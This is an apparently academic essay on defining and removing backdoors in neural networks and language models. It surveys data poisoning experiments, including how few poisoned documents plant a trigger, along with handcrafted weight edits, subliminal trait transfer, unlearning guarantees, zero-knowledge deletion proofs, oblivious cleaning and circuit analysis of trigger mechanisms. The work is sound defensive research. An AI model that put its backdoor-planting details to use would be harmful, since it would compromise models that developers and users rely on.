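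A second trigger, made of nine white lines, worked much less well, succeeding on 22% to 34% of images when the attacker had access and on 16% to 18% otherwise. This result suggests that some triggers are much harder to plant than others, although Shumailov and colleagues write that such an attacker can introduce "arbitrary behaviors" into any model trained by stochastic gradient descent.

The experiment is a serious problem for an origin-based definition. The network had never seen a poisoned example, so it was already what training without poisoned data would produce. It would therefore satisfy the definition while responding to the trigger 91% of the time. The experiment doesn't close the gap in the forging argument, however, because the team tried to reproduce the effect of poisoning and not the exact weights of a poisoned network.

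### Backdoors without training

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the weights of finished image-recognition networks so that the trigger activated a path to the attacker's chosen answer. On four standard tasks, including digit and face recognition, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3%. The attacker didn't need the original training data, only a small number of similar images.

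Deleting training examples would be pointless here, since none of them caused the backdoor. A wider definition could require the model to be as it would have been if the attacker had never interfered. The edited networks and the networks trained on selected clean batches would fail to meet it. The owner of a model trained on poisoned data can at least try to find the poisoned examples and retrain without them, but under the wider definition the owner would also have to rule out interference with the order of the data, the training software and the finished weights. Hong and colleagues recommend that companies that train models for others supply a cryptographic proof that they did the computation correctly, which would be a guarantee about the procedure.

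Some backdoors in language models also make it harder to say what counts as poisoned data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes backdoors that a model infers from its fine-tuning examples, although neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appears in them. A filter that searches the examples for either would find nothing. Retraining without the whole set would still remove the backdoor, but the owner would need a reason to suspect the set.

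Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can acquire a trait, such as a fondness for owls, by training on another model's output, even when that output is only lists of numbers. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. A fondness for owls isn't a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. But if an unwanted trait can spread this way, a list of numbers can be harmful because of which model wrote it, even if nothing in the list looks suspicious.

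### Poisoned data without a backdoor

Poisoned data can also fail to produce a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of each. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team considered a backdoor to be working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50.

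With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The number of documents mattered much more than their share of the data. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents were enough for both. The team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

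The grouping of the poisoned examples also made some difference. In further experiments with a trigger that switched the model's language from English to German, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, the same poisoned examples might produce a working backdoor in one run and not in another, depending on how the training program groups them.

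Two families of openly released language models are a useful comparison. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted harmless triggers in their own models so that other researchers could study them. Each trigger was a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger switched the model from English to French, and another switched it to German. The team trained the models once on each of 25,600 poisoned examples per language, among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 test documents, the triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the language and model size. The German trigger worked 98.3% of the time in the 8-billion-weight model, but when Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tried to trace how it worked, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, their results were too noisy to interpret.

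The developers of the other family, Apertus, used far fewer examples. They wrote 50 conversations in which a trigger follows an English question and the assistant replies in German, and included each one twice in the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from before any fine-tuning (*Apertus*, 2025). Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger did not work reliably when they tried it on the released models. They think the small number of examples is a plausible explanation.

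These were early tests, and the footnote gives no figures. The Apertus developers planted the trigger partly to test whether such behaviour survives later training, so the models may have learned it and then lost it. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. Whether or not the released Apertus models ever learned the behaviour, they had trained on poisoned data and did not have a reliable backdoor.

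The table puts these cases together.

| | Working backdoor | No reliable backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data in training | The Gaperon models; the models that Souly and colleagues trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents | The Apertus models that Antoun and colleagues tested; the models that Souly and colleagues trained with 100 poisoned documents |
| No poisoned data | The networks that Shumailov and colleagues trained on selected clean batches; the networks that Hong and colleagues edited by hand | The networks that Shumailov and colleagues trained normally for comparison |

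An origin-based definition distinguishes the top row from the bottom row, but checking whether a model is safe to use requires distinguishing the left column from the right.

One argument for being strict about the top right cell is that a failed attack could leave a model easier to attack later, so an owner has reason to care about poisoned data even if no trigger works yet. If a backdoor starts to work after a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, a model that has already seen 100 of them may need only another 150 or so. Souly and colleagues didn't test this directly, and clean training in between might undo the earlier progress.

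### Undoing the influence of poisoned examples

An owner who knows which examples are poisoned can try to remove their influence with approximate unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a range of these methods on image classifiers and language models, with several kinds of poisoning. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoned data, even with a fairly large amount of computation.

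This fits the forging experiments, in which the easiest examples to replace were those that had barely changed the weights. Poisoned examples are useful to an attacker only if they change the model. An unlearning method can therefore do well on ordinary deletion requests, where there is often little to undo, and still fail on poisoned examples.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, had more success with a method that doesn't try to cancel the original examples. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models, including triggers for switching language, writing in capitals and printing a fixed sentence. Then, for one trigger at a time, they inserted the trigger into ordinary text, left the text after it unchanged, and trained the model on the result. In 20 training steps, the model learned to ignore the trigger.

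Removing one backdoor often weakened others as well. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did removing the triggers for upper or lower case. Removing the trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. Training for the same number of steps on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also suppressing an attacker's unknown backdoor.

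The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Bouger and colleagues gave the model new examples of how to behave when the trigger appears, and judged success mainly by whether the trigger still worked. A model can pass that test without resembling one that never saw the poisoned data. For example, the defender suppressed the French trigger without using the trigger or any of the examples that had created it. This is encouraging for a behaviour-based definition, but it is weak evidence about whether the model meets an origin-based one.

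### A trigger or a natural feature?

The argument so far has assumed a clear difference between poisoned and clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data.

They support this with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on this data became more likely to classify other things as cats if those things wore a hat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious why a detector should flag them.

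The other example required no change to the data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary network classify the picture as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers work in a similar way on CIFAR-10. Retraining on the original data wouldn't help, because the networks learned to respond to tennis balls and antlers from that data.

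Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every method for detecting backdoors has to assume something. Some methods assume that poisoned examples look unusual in the network's internal state, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it. Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

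$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

which is the improvement from one more such example. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. By comparing networks that had seen different numbers of red squares, they could estimate $g$ and $s$.

Their detection method removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature. They defend the assumption that this feature is the attacker's trigger by arguing that otherwise some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This argument is sensible if the aim is to stop people from manipulating the model. But the method would flag a strong natural feature as readily as a planted one, so it doesn't establish where a feature came from.

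The argument rests on examples, not a general proof, and it concerns what someone can work out from the data alone. An owner who recorded who supplied each training example may still be able to tell which ones an attacker wrote. The argument therefore shows that the category of poisoned data can depend on facts about people that are not in the data, but not that the category is meaningless.

Suppose that, in the parcel model, the post office really takes 1 off the price of parcels with a star on the label. Honest records of its prices could then be identical to the records that included the attacker's additions. Training on either set, with the same random choices, gives $w=2$ and $v=-1$. The weights match at every step because the two data sets contain the same examples, so the match doesn't require forging, large batches or tolerance for error. The same weights therefore contain a backdoor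 planted by an attacker in one case and predict the postage correctly in the other.

The argument about deleted data applies to backdoors in one respect: the weights can't show whether an attacker wrote the examples behind a behaviour, because someone else could have written the same examples honestly. But the forging theorems leave open whether ordinary clean data could have produced a given backdoored model.

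### Too strict and too lax

An origin-based definition is too lax because it passes models that have a working backdoor but were never trained on poisoned data. Widening it to cover all interference by an attacker would rule out models backdoored through selected batches or edited weights, but it would still pass an ordinary ImageNet network that anyone can fool with a picture of a tennis ball.

It is also too strict, at least for someone who only wants to know whether the backdoor works. It fails a model that trained on a few poisoned examples but learned no usable backdoor from them. It also fails a model whose owner has thoroughly disabled the backdoor by further training, if the model still differs in other ways from one that never trained on the poisoned examples.

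One could relax the definition by comparing the models only on inputs that contain the trigger. A repaired model would pass if it responded to the trigger about as often as a model trained without poisoned data or interference. The Apertus models would pass, provided that clean models also answer in English when the input contains the trigger. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on selected batches would fail, because they put up to 91% of triggered images in the attacker's class, compared with about 10% under normal training. This standard is also more sensible than requiring a rate of zero, since even a clean network will sometimes put an image in the attacker's class by chance.

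But this is now a behavioural test, not a definition by origin. The passing mark depends on how an untampered model would behave, so someone has to train that model or estimate its behaviour.

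## Can removal be a property of the procedure instead of the resulting model?

Training is partly random, so training without the poisoned data could have produced many different models. One option is to define removal as a property of the owner's method. The method passes if the weights it produces follow nearly the same probability distribution as weights from retraining without the poisoned data. The test does not apply to a single set of weights.

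### The definition used in machine unlearning

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full data set and $U$ the examples to delete. The unlearning algorithm $R$ receives the trained model, the data and the deletion request. It provides $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $T$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[R(A(D),D,U)\in T]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus U)\in T]+\delta$$

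and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probabilities and has nothing to do with the tolerance for a training log. The other quantity, $\delta$, allows a small further difference.

Ginart and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, required the two distributions to be identical, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero. Guo and colleagues (2019) introduced the looser version in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They took its form from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output of an analysis. Sekhari and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, applied the unlearning algorithm to both models being compared, with an empty deletion request for the retrained one.

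The inequality is useful against backdoors because it holds for every set $T$. Let $T$ be the set of weights for which a given trigger works at least half the time, and suppose that one clean training run in a million ends in $T$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the unlearning algorithm leaves that backdoor working with probability at most about 1 in 90,000. The same reasoning applies to any other trigger, even an unknown one.

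But the owner has to know which examples to delete. If an attacker planted 200 dialogues and the owner finds 150, the guarantee compares the result with a model whose training data still include the other 50. The guarantee also can't improve on retraining. If the honest data alone teach the model to give a harmful link, nearly every retrained model will give it, and the inequality allows the unlearned model to do so too.

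Guarantees of this kind are also hard to get for large networks. Guo and colleagues proved theirs for linear models, whose loss has a single lowest point. They estimate how far the deletion would move that point, shift the weights accordingly, and rely on noise added during the original training to hide the remaining error. Sekhari and colleagues also assume a loss with this simple shape, which deep networks don't have.

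### An example with one weight

Suppose that a model has one weight $w$. Over many training runs its final value is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, with mean 1 if the data include the poison and mean 0 if they don't. For a given $w$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is

$$\ln\frac{p(w\mid\text{poison})}{p(w\mid\text{no poison})}=\frac{w^2-(w-1)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{w-0.5}{s^2}$$

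With $s=1$, a weight of 0.5 is equally likely whether or not the model was poisoned. A weight of 2 gives a log ratio of 1.5, which favours poisoning by about 4.5 to 1. If only one model in a thousand is poisoned, the probability of poisoning is still below half a per cent. With $s=0.1$, a weight of 1 gives a log ratio of 50, or odds of about $5\times10^{21}$ to 1, which would outweigh any realistic prior doubt.

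Weights can therefore be very strong evidence of where a model came from, but they don't define its origin, because a clean run could in principle end at 1, however rarely. The ratio also compares only two explanations, and someone who typed in the value 1 by hand would produce the same evidence as the poison. For a real network, an auditor would also have to know both distributions, and estimating them directly would mean training many models with the poison and many without.

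Suppose the owner of a poisoned model applies an unlearning method. The table gives the smallest $\delta$ for which each method meets the definition when $\varepsilon=0$.

| What the owner does | $s=0.1$ | $s=1$ | $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | over 0.999999 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Subtracts 0.9 from the weight | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Subtracts 1 from the weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 1 achieves perfect unlearning without retraining. Subtracting 0.9 leaves a tenth of the poison's average effect, and whether that matters depends on how noisy training is. When $s=10$, an owner who does nothing meets the definition with $\delta=0.04$. An origin-based definition would not count this as removal, since the poison moved the average weight just as far as before. But the poison makes little difference to the risk, because it changes the probability of any outcome by at most four percentage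 points.

An owner can't exploit this when the backdoor works reliably. If 99% of poisoned runs end with a working trigger and almost no clean runs do, then doing nothing meets the definition only if $\delta$ is nearly 0.99 or $\varepsilon$ is enormous. The definition therefore avoids the main fault of the weight-based one, which an untouched model could meet if clean training had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the same weights.

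### The retraining algorithm has to be fixed in advance

Thudi and colleagues argue that forging also defeats the comparison of distributions. If an owner can replace every batch that contains a deleted example, the owner can also choose how often to use each replacement. They describe a sampling rule under which training on the remaining data produces each sequence of checkpoints exactly as often as training on the full data did. The two distributions then match, up to the forging error, even though nobody has changed the model.

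This objection works only if the owner can choose the sampling rule afterwards. In the inequality above, $A$ is the same algorithm on both sides. If $A$ draws its batches uniformly at random, then a program that picks batches to imitate a poisoned run is a different algorithm, and its output isn't the relevant comparison. "Retraining without the data" is therefore incomplete as a standard, because the definition has to specify the training algorithm, including how it makes its random choices.

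Even then, an auditor can't tell from the weights whether the owner followed the method. With $s=1$ in the example above, an auditor who sees one weight and has to guess whether the owner subtracted 1 will be wrong at least 31% of the time. Thudi and colleagues therefore ask for both an unlearning procedure with the right properties and auditable evidence that the owner carried it out correctly. They apply this to methods with mathematical certificates too, since a certificate for an algorithm doesn't cover a model if the owner ran something else.

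### Proving that the algorithm was run

*zkUnlearner* attempts to supply that evidence with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The model's owner first publishes commitments to the training data and the model. A commitment hides its contents but prevents the owner from changing them later. After a deletion request, the owner retrains the model from scratch and proves that the new committed model results from running the stated training steps on the committed data without the deleted examples.

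To delete examples, the program multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by a bit $b_i$, which is 1 if example $i$ stays and 0 if it is deleted. The data set and the structure of the calculation never change, so the proof doesn't reveal which examples were deleted or how many. At each later deletion request, the program combines the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never become a 1.

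Such a proof would not stop an owner from picking convenient batches, so a verifiable random function chooses them. The function produces numbers that look random, along with a proof that the owner didn't select them. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, a forger could otherwise choose from about $3\times10^{23}$ batches, but the random function leaves only 103 in each pass through the data.

Deleting an example doesn't help if the remaining data contain a near copy, because honest training on the copy has nearly the same effect. *zkUnlearner* can flag examples whose gradients are very close to that of the deleted one, but what to do with them is an open question. The flagged examples may belong to someone else, and people could abuse the system to get legitimate data removed. This is less of a problem for backdoors. An attacker's examples often resemble one another, so near copies of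 a known poisoned example are worth investigating.

The published timings are for a single training step with batches of up to 50 examples. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, creating the proof took 0.94 seconds and checking it 0.2 seconds. The time to create a proof grows in proportion to the number of steps, so one pass through MNIST's 60,000 images in batches of 50, or 1,200 steps, would take about 19 minutes even for a network of that size. A language model has billions of weights instead of a few dozen. The system also covers only retraining from scratch, with approximate unlearning left for future work.

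The owner proves only that the new model was trained on the data they committed to. The proof is valid even if those data contain unnoticed poisoned examples.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

An owner who bought a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed a definition of removal for this situation in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns, and the seller may have arranged for certain returns to pass. They compare their solution to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

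One definition of a backdoor treats a model as a function from inputs to labels. Many such functions have an acceptably low average error on real data, and a backdoor is any procedure by which an attacker picks a particular one of them. This definition doesn't require a trigger or poisoned data, so it also covers weights that an attacker edited by hand.

A cleaning procedure can query the suspect function $\tilde f$ and may also use correctly labelled examples from the real distribution $\mathcal D$. For each $\mathcal D$, there must be an ideal distribution $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}$ of accurate models that doesn't depend on $\tilde f$, such as the distribution an honest training algorithm would produce. The procedure is secure if it outputs an accurate model that is essentially a draw from this ideal distribution, for every suspect function whose average error is at most $\varepsilon_0$.

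The definition fixes the ideal distribution before the attacker chooses the suspect function. The result must look the same whatever function the attacker supplies, so the attacker has almost no influence over it. The defender can check the error of $\tilde f$ on a modest number of labelled examples and doesn't have to trust the seller.

In the strongest version, "essentially" refers to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set:

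$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}_{\mathcal D})=\sup_T\big|\mathcal G(T)-\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}(T)\big|$$

This distance must be negligible. The condition is the unlearning inequality with $\varepsilon=0$, except that a distribution chosen by the defender replaces the one produced by retraining on a reduced data set. The owner therefore doesn't have to identify any poisoned examples.

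A weaker, loss-based version applies to models that predict numbers. For every input, the cleaned prediction must be within a margin $\delta_1$ of the ideal one, except with negligible probability. The attacker may still control where in that margin the prediction falls. If the tax authority audits returns that score above 50 and the margin is 2, the attacker could decide whether returns with an ideal score between 48 and 52 are audited. Goldwasser and colleagues show that random rounding reduces this control. Rounding to steps ten times as wide as the margin limits the attacker's effect on the probability of any outcome to about 10%, but allows errors of up to 11 times the margin.

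Neither version guarantees correct answers on every input, because the ideal models only have to be accurate on average. If the ideal distribution is that of ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, a cleaned network may still mistake other things for tennis balls when a tennis ball is in the picture, as long as an attacker didn't choose those mistakes.

### A program that corrects its own sums

The technique comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose that a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for $x+y$ directly, one can pick a random number $u$ and calculate

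$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\;+,\;P(y,-,u)\big)$$

With $n=100$, $x=27$, $y=68$ and $u=50$, the program computes $27+50=77$, $68-50=18$ and $77+18=95$. If an attacker had tampered only with the answer to $27+68$, this calculation would nearly always avoid that sum, because it uses it only when $u$ is 0 or 68. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

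The example assumes random errors. An attacker could tamper with every sum whose first number is 27, which is only 1% of all sums, and the first step above would always fail. A defence against deliberate tampering has to spread each query over the whole range of inputs, so that no query is likely to land on the small share the attacker has altered.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for linear functions of $n$ numbers when the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region (one without dents or holes). To find the answer at an input $x^*$, their procedure picks two points on a straight line with $x^*$. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region, so the suspect function is probably accurate there. The procedure draws a straight line through the two answers and reads off the value at $x^*$. It repeats this many times and takes the median. The procedure needs no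 labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$.

Global mitigation produces a complete new model, whereas local mitigation cleans one answer at a time and leaves the suspect model unchanged. That model's weights still contain the backdoor, and it would still respond to the trigger if someone queried it directly. But users of the whole system get clean answers, so the procedure satisfies a definition of removal.

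### Which functions the procedures can clean

The global procedure works for functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, and the weights in this sum are its Fourier coefficients. A function is $\tau$-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value.

Suppose that a tax return consists of 100 such answers and the correct decision is the majority of the first three:

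$$h(x)=\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$$

This function has four non-zero coefficients, each of size 0.5. The theorem then allows the seller's model to be wrong on up to about 0.17% of possible returns, and the seller can choose which ones. These errors change each coefficient by less than 0.004, so the original four stay close to 0.5 in size and the others stay close to zero.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large coefficients by querying the model, without checking all $2^{100}$ products. It returns the same four products for every model the seller could have supplied, so the seller can't influence the list. The defender then discards the seller's model, keeping only the list, and estimates the four coefficients from correctly labelled returns.

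Cleaning a model can take much less computation than learning the function from scratch. For functions that depend on at most $\log_2 n$ of their $n$ inputs, cleaning takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples. But the model must already be very accurate. For this class with $n=100$, it can be wrong on at most about three inputs in a million. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem requires an error rate of at most 0.7%, which excludes the 90% accurate tax model in Goldwasser and colleagues' own example.

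The procedure for linear functions also needs the suspect model to be very accurate, because the two points it picks are usually far from $x^*$, and small errors grow when the line through them is extended back to $x^*$. Guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit for a function of 1,000 numbers requires the suspect model to be within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. If the noise in the real labels is harmless, an improved version reduces this error growth and removes any systematic bias.

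Another version, for polynomials of degree $d$, fits a curve through $d+1$ points, and the error can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$. With the constants in the proof, this factor is more than $10^{18}$ for a polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the procedure has to recover the true function at every input. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a polynomial that is zero everywhere with $(1-\sum x_i^2)^{d/2}$ on a ball of radius 1. The two differ by 1 at the centre, but in high dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, where the second polynomial is almost zero. With 10,000 variables and degree 4, they differ by more than 0.0001 on only about $10^{-22}$ of the ball's volume. A suspect model that always outputs zero therefore approximates both very closely, and querying it can't show which polynomial gives the correct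 value at the centre.

### When cleaning is no cheaper than retraining

A defender with enough labelled data can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one, which trivially satisfies the definition. Cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than retraining, and there are two results on when that is impossible.

The first concerns procedures that must work for every distribution of inputs. Suppose the suspect model has no backdoor and is perfectly accurate. Querying it then gives the defender correct labels for inputs the defender chooses. An earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that, for learners that must handle any distribution, such queries give no real advantage over random examples. The learner can draw a large random sample, treat it as the full distribution, and answer its own queries from the sample's labels. Cleaning can therefore take far fewer resources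 than retraining only if the defender knows something about the distribution.

The second result concerns functions in which each input's label is an independent coin toss, so the labels of some inputs give no information about the rest. A cleaning procedure with $k$ examples and $q$ queries can do no better than memorise up to $k+q$ labels and guess the others. A learner with about twice that many random examples does equally well.

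Both results assume that the defender can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a defender who can also read the weights, or who knows that the function is a neural network of a certain type, could do better.

### How close this comes to language models

None of the procedures can clean a language model. They need a known rule relating the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for random other inputs, such as the rule that the answers lie on a straight line. Nobody knows such a rule for prompts. Random strings of tokens are mostly gibberish, so the model's answers to them mean little, and an ordinary question has many acceptable replies. Guarantees that depend on an error rate of a few in a million, or on a single correct number, therefore don't apply to language models.

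Distillation is a more practical option. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights instead of the teacher's, a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this on unwanted capabilities. They first took a model with an unwanted capability and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data. Its behaviour changed to match, but a little further training brought the capability back. They then trained a randomly initialised student on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning, and the student learned the desired behaviour without the hidden capability. They also tried a variant that required less computation, in which the student was a copy of the teacher with noise added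 to its weights. At its strongest setting, this variant resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

These experiments did not involve backdoors. Whether distillation removes a backdoor would depend on how the teacher responds during distillation. For example, the shop's model linked to a fraudulent website when customers mentioned a silver kettle. If the shop distilled that model using real customers' questions, and 200 of those questions mentioned the kettle, the student would be trained on as many bad examples as the attacker had originally planted. If the shop first fine-tuned the teacher until it stopped giving the link, the student would be trained only on good replies to those questions, and would have no obvious way to acquire the blocked connection that remained in the teacher's weights.

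However, students often learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities, not just its replies. A teacher that never gives the link in 1,000 tests may still assign it a slightly raised probability, which the student would copy. Subliminal learning could also transfer the backdoor. In experiments, it depended on the two models having the same starting point, which is a reason to start the student from fresh random weights instead of a noisy copy of the teacher.

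Distillation doesn't meet Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, which requires the result to be almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. A student imitates its teacher, so different teachers produce different students. Distillation could guarantee removal only if someone proved a limit on how much an attacker can convey through outputs that look normal. Without such a proof, the owner has to test the student for the backdoor as they would any other model.

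## Can removal mean that the trigger's circuit is gone?

A mechanism-based definition requires the mechanism behind a backdoor to be gone from the weights, not just blocked as it was in the shop's model. To apply the definition, someone has to identify which parts of the network make up the mechanism. Researchers have traced such mechanisms in some detail in a few language models, but their results don't identify one set of parts whose loss would mean the mechanism is gone.

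### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer in turn updates these lists. Gaperon-8B, one of the models with planted language-switching triggers, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens' lists to the current token's list, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately.

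Both kinds of component add their output to what is already in the list, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. It allows a component in an early layer to affect one in the last layer directly. At the end, the model uses the list at the last token to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

A circuit is a minimal set of components that together carry out a behaviour. In the shop's model, the trigger's circuit might consist of attention heads that combine information about "silver" and "kettle" at one token, and MLPs that respond to the combination by raising the scores of the link's tokens.

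### Testing a component by replacing its output

The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching. Kulumba and colleagues applied it to the trigger that makes Gaperon-8B switch to French, using three runs. In the first run, the model receives an English text followed by the trigger, and the program saves every component's output. In the second, noise replaces the trigger, so the model continues in English. The third repeats the second, except that one component's output comes from the first run. If the model shifts back towards French, that component carries information about the trigger.

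To measure the shift, they take the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is this difference, the component's share of the effect is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{noise}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{trigger}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{noise}}}\times 100\%$$

The difference was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%.

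The test also works in the other direction. One can start from the triggered run, disable a single component, and see whether the French goes away. The two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose that a backdoor uses two components:

| | Either component is enough | Both components are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one component when the trigger is absent | The backdoor works | Nothing happens |
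| Disable one component when the trigger is present | Nothing happens | The backdoor fails |

If either of two components is enough for the trigger to work, disabling them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though together they are the whole mechanism. A researcher would have to disable components in combination, and Gaperon-8B's 1,024 attention heads can form more than $10^{23}$ sets of ten.

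### Features with overlapping directions

A mechanism is sometimes better described in terms of directions in the residual stream than in terms of components. A model often represents a feature of the text, such as its language, as one of these directions. The further the residual stream's vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a model can represent more features than that if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well as long as few of the features are present at once.

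Suppose that a model stores three features in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The model computes each feature's strength as the dot product of its direction with the current state, and sets negative results to zero. If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the three dot products are $-\tfrac12$, 1 and $-\tfrac12$, so the model correctly registers only that feature.

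Suppose that $f_1$ represents the trigger, and a defender deletes its direction by subtracting the part of every state that lies along it. This also damages the other two features, which have nothing to do with the trigger. They become $(0,\,0.87)$ and $(0,\,-0.87)$, so each keeps 87% of its length, but they now point in opposite directions. The second feature on its own gives a reading of 0.75 instead of 1. When the second and third features are both present with strength 1, they cancel out, and each gives a reading of 0 instead of 0.5.

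The damage depends on how much the directions overlap. If a feature's direction has dot product $c$ with the deleted one (both of length 1), the feature keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. In the plane, $c$ is $-\tfrac12$. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, $|c|$ is typically about 1/64, and the feature loses only about 0.01% of its length. Deleting one direction from a large model could therefore be almost harmless, unless the trigger's direction overlaps heavily with a feature that the model needs, such as ordinary French. The defender could instead edit the component that writes the trigger feature, which would leave the other features intact if that component does nothing else.

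### From a few early layers to many

The first studies of small models suggested that a backdoor might have a fairly specific location. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. In toy models, replacing a single MLP's output could remove the backdoor completely. In a model with 355 million weights, it only lowered the attack success rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%. The MLPs in early layers mattered most, but removing components from the very first layer made the model incoherent.

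They also replaced two early MLPs with linear substitutes. By changing only the substitutes' strength, they could restore the backdoor or weaken it further. This is good evidence that those MLPs took part in the mechanism, though the method could not restore the backdoor after more than two MLPs were removed.

Li and Kim found a much less localised mechanism in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model with 32 layers and about 7 billion weights. They had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew how the poisoned training had changed each weight and could undo the changes in chosen parts of the model.

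| Changes undone | Backdoor |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention | Persists |
| All changes to MLPs | Eliminated |
| Changes to the MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive layers | Persists |
| Changes to the MLPs in 12 or more consecutive layers | Eliminated |
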